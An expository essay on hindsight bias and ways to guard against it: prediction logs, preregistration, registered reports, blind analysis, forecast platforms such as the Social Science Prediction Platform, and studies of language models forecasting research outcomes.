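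Of the 119 students who had expected a positive relation, 42 (35%) said yes, compared with 7 of the 52 (13%) who had expected a negative one. Students therefore drew different conclusions from the same plot depending on what they had expected. Still, about two-thirds of those who had expected a positive relation did not claim to see one. The researchers regard "yes" as the better reading of the plot, so those who had expected a positive relation were more often right.

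This difference can't be attributed to written predictions, because all 171 students stated an expectation first and no comparison group simply looked at the plot. Nobody knows whether saying the expectation aloud made it stronger. The researchers also did not assign the expectations at random. Students who already believed that money makes people happy may have answered partly from that belief, since asking what wealth "leads to" almost invites them to. An experimenter could separate these effects by having a random half of the students state their expectation before seeing the plot and the other half afterwards, although hindsight might alter the second half's answers.

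Yanai and Lercher give the 1919 eclipse as a famous case. Arthur Eddington expected Einstein's theory to be right and presented his measurements as clear support for it, although others could have read them as favoring Newton or as inconclusive. A written prediction would not have prevented this, since everyone already knew the numbers each theory implied. A rule for handling doubtful measurements, fixed before anyone had seen them, might have helped. Clinical trials go further by hiding each patient's treatment from the people who assess the patients. The researcher with the language model can do something similar by asking a colleague who doesn't know her prediction to grade the unclear answers.

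### The shortage of tests on researchers

Direct tests of advance prediction on working researchers are scarce. In most of these experiments, students or children answered questions that an experimenter had chosen. Some experiments involved professionals, such as the radiologists, or the 194 neuropsychologists in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* by Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988). But those professionals were judging patients' cases rather than running their own studies, with theories they had defended for years.

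A laboratory could directly test the effect of writing predictions. Before each experiment, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether she writes one. Some weeks later, a colleague who doesn't know how the coin landed reads her notes and counts how often a result changed her plans and how often she noticed something she had not set out to measure. The first count would measure a possible benefit of predicting, and the second a possible drawback.

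Testing whether predictions help a single researcher would take many experiments. Suppose 20% of results normally change her plans and predicting raises this to 30%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need about 290 experiments with predictions and 290 without. Few researchers run that many in several years, so a useful test would probably have to combine records from many laboratories.

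## Informal and formal preregistration

A private prediction log mostly helps the person who keeps it. Other people still can't tell whether a researcher had her hypothesis before she saw the data, or how many analyses she tried before she found one she liked. Preregistration lets them check, because she puts her hypotheses and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped record before she sees the data. Websites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted offer forms where she can state what she expects to find, how much data she will collect, what she will exclude and which statistical tests she will run.

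In a registered report, a journal accepts a study before any results exist. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, reviewers first judge the research question and the plan. If the journal approves them, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a similar system that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson started at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s.

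Informal preregistration takes much less work than formal preregistration. The researcher shares her prediction with colleagues or posts it publicly, without a registry or a fixed analysis plan. A short message to her group is enough, such as "I'm 70% confident that training on sums will raise the score by at least 5 points."

### What each kind of record fixes

Hindsight bias changes what a researcher thinks she expected. It can also lead her to present a hypothesis she formed after seeing the results as one she held before, which psychologists call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Some people do this knowingly, but someone who misremembers can do it in good faith. The message to her group protects her against both errors, because she and her colleagues can reread it.

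The message does much less to stop her from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. She could drop a training run that went badly, count only the problems that involve arithmetic, or give credit for partly correct answers. Suppose that training on sums makes no difference and she tries five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Her chance of at least one false alarm is

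1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Because her analyses would share data, the true figure would be lower than 23%, but still above 5%. Psychologists call it p-hacking when someone keeps adjusting the analysis until the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. It doesn't require bad intentions. Even a researcher who runs only one analysis may have picked it because of something she noticed in the data.

A formal plan can specify the analysis without recording what the researcher expects. She might specify the number of runs, the 500 problems, the grading script and the statistical test, yet write only that training on sums "will affect" the score. If the score then falls by nine points, she has analyzed the data honestly but has no record that she thought the fall unlikely. Wagenmakers, in *The Pros and Cons of Preregistration*, compares preregistration to an inoculation against hindsight bias and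 several other biases. It protects against hindsight bias only if the researcher writes down what she expects. The usual forms have a space for a hypothesis but not for how probable she thinks it is, so she has to add that number herself.

Physicists often use another safeguard, blind analysis, in which they work on data that someone has disguised. The muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast the spin of muons, heavier relatives of electrons, turns in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret. The team could then look for faults and improve its methods without knowing whether a change brought the answer closer to the theoretical value. In 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished, the team learned the clock's true rate and calculated the result.

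Blind analysis lets researchers respond to problems in the data that they could not have foreseen, while a preregistered plan has to anticipate them. But it works only if someone can disguise the data without making them useless. It also does not prevent hindsight bias, because researchers can take part without stating what they expect.

| Practice | Does it record what the researcher expected? | Does it fix the analysis before she knows the result? |
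|---|---|---|
| Informal preregistration | Yes, often with a credence | Usually only the rule for judging the prediction |
| Preregistration | Yes, but seldom with a credence | Yes, if the plan is detailed |
| Registered report | Yes, but seldom with a credence | Yes, and reviewers have approved the plan |
| Blind analysis | No | Yes, with the help of disguised data |

### Fewer positive results

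If preregistration stops researchers from convincing themselves that their predictions succeeded, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

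It is hard to believe that 96% is the natural success rate of psychological research. Even if every hypothesis were true, the average study would need a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and many psychology studies are too small for that. The figure of 44% is much easier to explain. For example, if half of all hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time, the share of positive results will be

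0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%.

Something must therefore be filtering or improving the results in ordinary papers, but the comparison can't identify it because registered reports differ from ordinary papers in several ways at once. Their authors have a fixed plan that reviewers have improved, and the journal can't reject the paper for a dull result. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, although an earlier version of the paper, *An excess of positive results*, found that leaving out direct replications only raised the registered reports' share of positive results from 44% to 50%. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in bias "a plausible factor".

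*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

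Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, about half of these trials might have counted as successes, which is close to the earlier rate. This is the best evidence in the study that registration mattered. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the drop, because nearly all trials of this size get published.

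Still, Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They found that trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, and that industry ties, which should have pushed results upward, were common in the later trials. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Because every later trial was on the registry and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so registration can't have shaped those projects from the start.

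The results for ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, are less encouraging. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered studies, but the shares of positive results were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and the required sample size was calculated beforehand in 55% of them, compared with 23% of the others.

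The two percentages measure slightly different things. In the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted results that matched a registered hypothesis. For the other studies they had no list of hypotheses, so they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones. That probably lowered the figure for those studies and may have hidden a real difference. Van den Akker and colleagues also warn that researchers who choose to preregister may be more conscientious to begin with.

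A journal's promise to publish may matter more than the plan does, which would be consistent with both sets of psychology results. Nobody can be sure while researchers decide for themselves whether to preregister. A funder could get stronger evidence by requiring preregistration from a random half of its grant holders.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Researchers don't always follow the plans they preregister. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first articles to earn a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plan fully, and in 1 more the researchers disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure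 that the researchers did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data.

Some departures from preregistered plans were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. Others were necessary, since a planned test may turn out not to suit the data. Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own plan after realizing it treated the two groups of studies unfairly. They reported the result both ways, and the difference was negligible. Readers can judge a change like that only if it is disclosed.

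Changes to hypotheses are more worrying if the concern is hindsight. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the published articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, more than half added one, and about a fifth reversed or otherwise changed the direction of one. Hindsight bias would lead someone to reverse a prediction, but the comparison can't show whether the researchers misremembered their hypotheses, made a mistake or deliberately rewrote them.

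The problem is also common in medicine. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools data on 6,314 studies, mostly clinical, and estimates that the main outcome differs between registration and publication in between 29% and 37% of studies. Many of the underlying articles did not report whether the authors had disclosed the change, so the share of hidden changes must be lower. In one trial, journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce the mismatches.

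### Weak theories and good plans

Szollosi and colleagues, in *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, make a more basic objection. They argue that a statistical test is informative about a theory only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory. If a theory is only that stress affects memory, it doesn't specify which kind of memory to test, how large the effect should be or what result would count against it. Psychologists can preregister a test of that theory, follow the plan perfectly and still learn little about the theory. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect that filling in a form will help anyone think of a better one.

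They first circulated the paper in 2019 under the title *Preregistration is redundant, at best*, which provoked several replies. In *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, Wagenmakers went through it sentence by sentence and, seemingly to his own surprise, agreed with nearly all of the main arguments. He accepts that a strong theory would leave researchers little freedom in their analysis, but points out that even astrophysicists, who have strong theories, keep analysts from seeing the raw results. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends the practice as "harm reduction", a public health term for limiting the damage from habits people are unlikely to give up. Psychologists will go on testing weak theories for years, but they can at least avoid fooling themselves about the results.

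Donkin and Szollosi then explained in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that by "redundant" they meant only that preregistration is not a sign of good science. The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. The critics are right that readers can't tell from a preregistration badge whether the hypothesis was worth testing. But a weak theory is also flexible, which makes a written record of predictions more useful, even though the record can't fix the theory.

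*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, by Devezer and colleagues, argues that preregistration neither guarantees statistical rigor nor is necessary for it. A researcher who sticks to a faulty plan can draw invalid conclusions, and one with no plan can draw valid ones if she uses the right methods and accounts for every choice she made. *The torture of straw men*, a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, argues that reformers don't make some of the claims the paper criticizes. Devezer and colleagues' argument is logically correct, but few researchers can account for every choice they made, let alone the ones they would have made if the data had looked different.

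Other critics fear that plans will make research timid. *preregistration is a floor not a ceiling* (2024) argues that settling the default analysis frees researchers to spend their effort on new ideas. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity and rated the registered reports as more rigorous. Authors had again chosen their own format, so better researchers may have written the registered reports.

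Researchers may also adapt to the rules. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz grants that preregistration makes p-hacking harder and somewhat reduces publication bias, but argues that it does not change scientists' incentives.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers already have a safeguard that resembles blind analysis. They train a model on one part of their data, use a second part to choose between versions, and test the final version once on a third part. In some competitions, the organizers keep the test answers secret from entrants.

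This doesn't stop researchers from choosing a question that makes their model look good. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. If researchers ask whether a post will get at least 10 reposts, their model can be right almost 100% of the time, because hardly any posts do. If they ask how many reposts it will get, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. Researchers who tried both could publish only the first result.

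Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two steps. Before training, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare their model with. After training, but before the final test, they record the finished model and any changes to the first registration. They may explore the data beforehand as long as they don't look at how the inputs relate to the outcome.

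Hofman and colleagues tried preregistration with six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Before the session, the students received the data with the outcomes shuffled, so that they could study each variable without seeing what predicted depression. Several found it hard to commit to one analysis. One registered a way of filling in missing answers, later thought of a better one, and kept the original because it was in the plan. When asked what they would do if the final score was lower than expected, three said they would adjust the model and reuse the test data. Unless they reported this, their published score would be too optimistic. With six students and no comparison group, the exercise can reveal difficulties in following the procedure but not whether the procedure improves results.

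Other researchers had already tried registered reports. Authors submitted proposals without results to workshops at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019 and the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments, which the authors ran afterwards. The format did not spread quickly, and in 2023 Hofman and colleagues were still writing about introducing preregistration to the field.

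People who evaluate language models have a lot of freedom of this kind. They choose the wording of the questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and the grading method, and any of these can change the score. Some now fix part of this in advance. For example, researchers preregistered a set of questions for a 2025 study of emergent misalignment (harmful behavior that spreads well beyond what a model was trained on). An evaluator who wants to learn from surprises should also write down the score she expects.

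### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Before it finished training GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, OpenAI recorded the score it expected the model to get on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes this forecast, which used only information OpenAI had before training started.

They measured how often smaller models solved each problem, then extrapolated. The largest of these models had used a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They assumed that, for problems of similar difficulty,

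average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is the computing power used in training and α and k are numbers they fitted to the smaller models. Suppose that a thousandfold increase in C halves the left-hand side. Halving a logarithm means taking a square root, so a problem that the small model solves 20% of the time becomes one that the large model solves about 45% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

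The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. It says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This forecast was impressive because the researchers had to extrapolate so far. But OpenAI published it together with the result, so outsiders have to trust the company about the date and about whether it made other forecasts that failed. The forecast also concerned a kind of task on which smaller models had improved steadily. The same report describes a test called "hindsight neglect", which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it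 did very well.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before training future large models, and hoped others would do the same. Meta made a similar forecast for the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024. It used much smaller models to predict the model's score on a set of school science questions, and the prediction was only slightly too low. Like OpenAI, Meta published the forecast and the result together. Either company could have let outsiders verify when it made its forecast by publishing a hash of the forecast before training ended.

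## Asking experts and language models to forecast a study's result

A researcher's log or preregistration records what she expected, but not what the rest of her field expected, which she may need to know when she presents a finding. Counts (2019), in *Were those experiment results really so predictable?*, quotes the economist Stefano DellaVigna describing how a researcher presents years of work and someone in the audience blurts out, "But we knew this already!" DellaVigna thinks that in most such cases someone would have said the same about the opposite result. Hindsight also distorts people's guesses about what others expected, so the presenter needs forecasts from people like her critic, collected before anyone knew the result.

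### The 2019 proposal

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed in *Predict science to improve science* that social scientists routinely collect forecasts of study results. They observed that researchers often judge a new result by how surprising it is, but have no systematic record of what their field believed before the study or how its views changed afterwards.

They thought forecasts could also help with null results, in which a study finds no clear effect. Journals rarely publish these, even when the methods are rigorous and the question is important. Researchers usually compare an estimate with zero, so a null result looks like a failure to find anything. If experts had forecast a large effect, researchers could compare the estimate with that forecast instead, and perhaps show that the experts were wrong.

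This works only if the study is precise enough. Suppose experts expect, on average, that training a model on sums will raise its score by 5 points. A study then estimates a rise of 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −1.5 to 2.5. A 5-point rise doesn't fit these data, so the experts have learned something. If the interval ran from −6 to 7, the data would fit both a 5-point rise and no rise at all, and the experts would have learned very little. (These numbers are invented.)

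An average forecast can hide how surprising a result is. If half the experts forecast a rise of 10 points and the other half forecast none, the average is 5, but half of them expected a null result. Researchers should therefore report the spread of the forecasts as well as the average. Better still, they can ask each expert how probable she thinks different sizes of effect are.

DellaVigna and colleagues' third argument was that forecasts can help researchers choose what to study. They imagined a team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three. If the team has recorded forecasts for several years, it knows whose forecasts to trust and can drop the ideas those people expect to fail. It can also choose the tests it would learn most from. In Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, Vivalt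 suggests concentrating on studies where people are most uncertain or where the result is most likely to change a policy.

### How the prediction platform works

In 2019 the three economists launched a trial version of a website for collecting forecasts. It is now called the Social Science Prediction Platform, is led by DellaVigna and Vivalt, and is free to use. A researcher writes a survey and uploads it. Once the staff approve it, she can send it to people she has chosen or open it to all registered researchers or to the public.

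The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* recommends surveys that take 10 to 15 minutes. The researcher describes the study in a page or two, including who took part and what the treatment was, then explains how she will measure the outcome and asks for a forecast. By default, the platform adds questions about how confident forecasters are and whether they have done research on the topic or in the same setting.

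Researchers can collect forecasts before they gather data, partway through, or after they have the data but before they look at the results. The guide advises against waiting until the results are out, unless the researcher had already specified which outcomes to ask about. Otherwise she might ask only about her strangest result, which could make her study look more surprising than it was even if the forecasters don't know the results. According to BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*, the platform records when each forecast came in, so outsiders can check whether it came before the results.

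The Social Science Prediction Platform uses surveys instead of a market so that forecasters don't see each other's best guesses before making their own, according to its *FAQ*. The platform also pays a panel of regular forecasters so that every survey gets enough answers. Surveys now typically receive about 50 responses, according to the platform's *Newsletters*. The platform now lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors whose registered reports it has accepted to collect forecasts before they have outcome data.

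David McKenzie and Edward Miguel describe several uses of the platform in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* Researchers in Sierra Leone compared three ways of paying community health workers and their supervisors, and the most successful was not the one most forecasters had picked. McKenzie's own team tested three ways to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia, and the effects were smaller than experts had predicted. The team also found that local experts greatly overestimated how many people were still migrating. Asking about current migration is useful because a program can't prevent many departures if few people are leaving.

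### Experts and crowds

A survey of experts can show what a field expected even if their forecasts were wrong. Accuracy matters more when researchers use the forecasts to decide what to test.

DellaVigna and Pope measured how well experts forecast the results of an online experiment on what makes people work harder at a task. The experiment had 18 versions, which differed mainly in one paragraph of the instructions, according to their VoxEU column. Some versions offered payment, and others relied on social preferences or on psychological encouragement without money. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 versions. The average of their forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the experts.

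This advantage has a simple mathematical explanation. For any set of forecasts of one number,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Averaging experts' forecasts removes the errors on which they differ, but not an error they all share. Suppose the true effect is 4 points and three experts forecast 1, 6 and 8. Their average forecast is 5, which is only 1 point too high and closer than any of the three. The experts' squared errors average about 9.7, while the squared error of the average forecast is 1. The difference, about 8.7, is the variance of the forecasts. If each expert had forecast 3 points higher, the variance would have been the same, but the average would have been 8, which is 4 points too high.

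DellaVigna and Pope found that experts as a group had smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ranking the versions from least to most effective. Among the experts, accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank, field or experience with similar settings. Counts reports that doctoral students did best of all. DellaVigna and Pope also identified non-experts who forecast better than the experts, and they checked this on forecasts they had not used to select them. These findings about accuracy surprised the forecasters.

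DellaVigna and Pope report in *What Motivates Effort?* (2018) that a sizeable share of experts expected very low pay to reduce effort by crowding out people's own motivation, which did not happen. Psychologists, behavioral economists and standard economists made similar forecasts, so this error did not simply reflect their training. DellaVigna and Pope also found that predictions based on earlier studies of similar treatments were less accurate than the experts' forecasts.

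One experiment with one task can't show how well experts forecast in general, so DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, which had received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in the study's field again made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so the platform has good reason to ask about confidence, but not to give confident people more weight.

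This optimism could lead researchers who use forecasts to plan a study to recruit too few participants. The number a study needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If experts forecast an effect twice its true size, a researcher who relies on them will recruit only a quarter of the people she needs and will probably get an uninformative null result. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts to correct for past optimism and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

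Crowds seem especially useful for choosing between options, because their optimism about one option partly cancels their optimism about the other. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, 863 academic experts forecast the effects of programs such as psychotherapy and job-skills training. Only 65% of individual experts identified which of two policies had the larger effect, but averaging 30 experts' forecasts gave the right answer 86% of the time.

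*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared simple models' forecasts with experts' across five studies, including DellaVigna and Pope's, and found the models at least as accurate. A researcher who only wants the most accurate forecast may therefore do better with a simple model, but she still needs the experts if she wants to know what her field believed.

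### Whether forecasts rescue null results

McKenzie and Miguel think that a null result may be easier to publish if people had been fairly sure the treatment would work. Marc Winokur, commenting on DellaVigna and colleagues' proposal, recalled a randomized trial of a child welfare reform in Colorado. Some of the people affected had expected the reform to make children less safe, but the trial found no difference in safety. Winokur said people accepted the research more readily because their expectations were on record. However, the null result was good news, and nobody knows how people would have received it without the forecasts.

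In *The Null Result Penalty* (2024), Felix Chopra and colleagues asked economists to evaluate descriptions of studies, and varied whether a study had found a large, statistically significant effect or a null result. The economists rated studies with null results as less publishable, less important, lower in quality and even less precise, although the sample size and the precision of the estimates were the same. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did.

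Some of the descriptions shown to the economists also included experts' forecasts. The penalty for a null result was larger when the experts had predicted a large effect. This is the opposite of the effect intended in the 2019 proposal, since these null results contradict what the field believed.

The economists may have treated the forecast as evidence that something had gone wrong with the study. This can be reasonable. Suppose 10% of studies are botched and a botched study always gives a null result. If experts are right to give a real effect a probability of 90%, and a sound study always detects a real effect, a null result has probability 0.1 from botched studies and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from sound ones. The chance that a study with a null result was botched is then

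0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 53%.

If the experts had put the probability of an effect at only 50%, this chance would be about 18%. A surprising null result therefore needs better evidence that the researchers delivered the treatment properly and measured the outcome well. But this doesn't justify rating an equally precise estimate as less precise, so the economists made at least some mistakes.

The platform's own data also weaken this promise, because if forecasters usually overestimate effects, a result below their average forecast is normal. Besides the Gambian study, McKenzie and Miguel describe one in which housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan also typically had smaller effects than predicted. A researcher who wants to show that her null result is surprising should first correct the forecasts for this optimism.

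Researchers can still use forecasts to respond to the claim that everyone expected a null result. Registered reports are a more direct way to get null results published, because the journal decides whether to accept a study before its result exists.

### Language models and leakage

Experts have limited time, while a language model can forecast hundreds of studies in an afternoon. But the model's training data may include the results, a problem researchers call leakage. The model is then in the same position as a person who already knows the outcome. Fischhoff's students could not set aside an outcome when he asked them to, and there is little reason to trust a model to do so just because it is instructed to.

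Researchers can get a genuine forecast from a language model long after every expert in the field has heard the result, if they use a model whose training data ends before the result first appeared. Developers usually state this cutoff date. For example, a result that first appeared in July 2024 shouldn't be in the training data of a model with a June 2024 cutoff, and the model won't have access to it later unless someone trains the model further or lets it search for the result.

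The wording of a question can give away the answer too. Luo and colleagues introduced a test called BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025). The forecaster sees two versions of a published study's abstract, with the same background and methods but with the results altered in one, and has to pick the original. Language models did better than neuroscientists. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues object that the task is easy, since even a small model with some extra training gets more than 80% right.

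A model could pass this test by noticing which result fits the rest of the abstract. Scientists write the background section of an abstract after they know what they found, and they tend to mention whatever makes the finding seem to follow. A forecaster who reads it benefits from some of their hindsight, even if she has never seen the study. Choosing between two given results is also easier than saying in advance what a study will find.

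### Predicting which research idea works

Wen and colleagues set a harder task. They gave a forecaster descriptions of two ideas from AI research, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of tests. They took the ideas from published papers but told the program that wrote the descriptions to leave out the results. They required at least one idea in each of their 1,585 test pairs to have appeared after June 1, 2024, the cutoff date of the language model GPT-4.1. Their system could search for related papers, but only those from before that date.

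GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the pairs right with this search tool, and other leading models did about as well. After Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it got 77% right. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45% to 54%. The researchers take this small gain as a sign that there was no simple trick for spotting the winner.

The researchers describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%, so an untrained model that scored 52% may have had some ability to predict results but answered inconsistently.

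Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers who work on language. In groups of five, they judged 45 pairs in their own areas, each spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the errors were independent, this gap would be about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weaker evidence than the paper's phrase "by a large margin" suggests. Even the best expert in each area, chosen after the answers were scored, gave a combined total of 27 correct answers.

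The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. On average, each expert's answer matched the majority of her group 75% of the time. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. The experts evidently had no strong shared expectation about which ideas would work, so their answers would give little support to someone who later called one of the results obvious.

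The system may have learned to recognize the style of a winning idea. To test this, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which did not mislead the system. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other superficial features, such as more complicated mathematics. Across the 289 features they kept, the system averaged 81% accuracy when the feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it did not. It seems to rely on such features somewhat, but it can usually pick the winner without them.

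The best protection against leakage is to use unpublished results. Wen and colleagues obtained 33 pairs, each made up of a new idea and an existing method, from a study in which researchers had spent about 100 hours testing each idea. The system got 21 right (63.6%), but someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report the score for always choosing the existing method, or always the new one, which would have been another useful comparison.

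### Agents that predict their own experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (October 2026) asked models to forecast experiments that they had designed themselves. He gave six models seven papers on language processing published in the previous two months. Each model worked as an agent, able to read, search and plan over many steps. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments on its own and five as a team of copies. For each experiment, it registered a hypothesis and the probability of a specific event, such as "the difference exceeds 5 points". Another agent then ran all 415 experiments. The models can't have read the results, since the experiments had not yet been run, but they may have read about similar work.

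Kanke also gave the paper and the registrations to a fresh copy of the same model, which had not designed the experiments and could not search. The table shows both sets of Brier scores, where lower is better. It also shows the score from giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of that model's events that occurred. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

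| Model that designed the experiments | Events that occurred | Score from always giving that share | Designer's score | Fresh copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.247 |
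| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 |

Five of the six designers beat the constant forecast, so the models had some ability to predict their own experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored best partly because its events were rare, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. Overall, the designers scored 0.006 better than the fresh copies, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse, so their extra reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage. Averaging helped here too, since the mean forecast of six outside models scored 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the designers.

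Human researchers may still know more about their experiments than an outsider does. Kanke had no human forecasters for comparison, and the registrations had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out the experiment. An outside reader therefore had most of the relevant information, far more than a researcher's one-line log entry would provide.

The study also shows that whether an event counts as having occurred can depend on the resolution criterion. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors damage its output more than random errors of the same size. Reviewers, who were also language models, read all four results as support for the idea. The event occurred for the three agents that had required a difference of 5 points, but not for the fourth, which had required 8. Across the study, reviewers found half of the sound experiments whose events did not occur to be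 informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. A researcher who reviews her log should therefore check what each failed prediction implies about her theory, as well as how she marked it.

### Explanations that don't improve the forecast

Models, like people, can produce a convincing reason for almost any forecast. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested whether such reasons make forecasts better. A language model forecast how a change to a machine learning experiment would affect its result. In one condition, it saw only a description of the experiment and the change. In another, it also saw an explanation that a model had written for that case, and in a third, an explanation borrowed from another case. An explanation earns credit if

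average error without it − average error with it > 0,

and if it also does better than the borrowed one.

One set of 72 cases used Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests for toxic chemicals. The experiments changed how a simple program predicted the test results, and the forecaster had to say how much its accuracy would change. Ning and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They asked for every forecast twice to see how much the answers differed.

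| What the forecaster saw | Average error | Average difference between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| Description and its own explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| Description and a borrowed explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

Explanations made the forecaster much more consistent but hardly changed its accuracy, and a borrowed explanation did as well as the right one. Explanations also made a second model more consistent when it forecast from the same material, but its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202. Someone who saw only the consistent answers could easily mistake consistency for knowledge.

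The comparison with borrowed explanations is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. In the Tox21 cases, the borrowed explanation came from the same test and the same change, with a different random starting point. The change moved accuracy in the same direction in 27 of 36 such pairs, so the borrowed explanation was often nearly right. But this can't explain why the right explanation failed to beat the description alone. Ning and colleagues also found no confirmed gain in accuracy in their other two sets of experiments, although the margins of error don't rule out small benefits.

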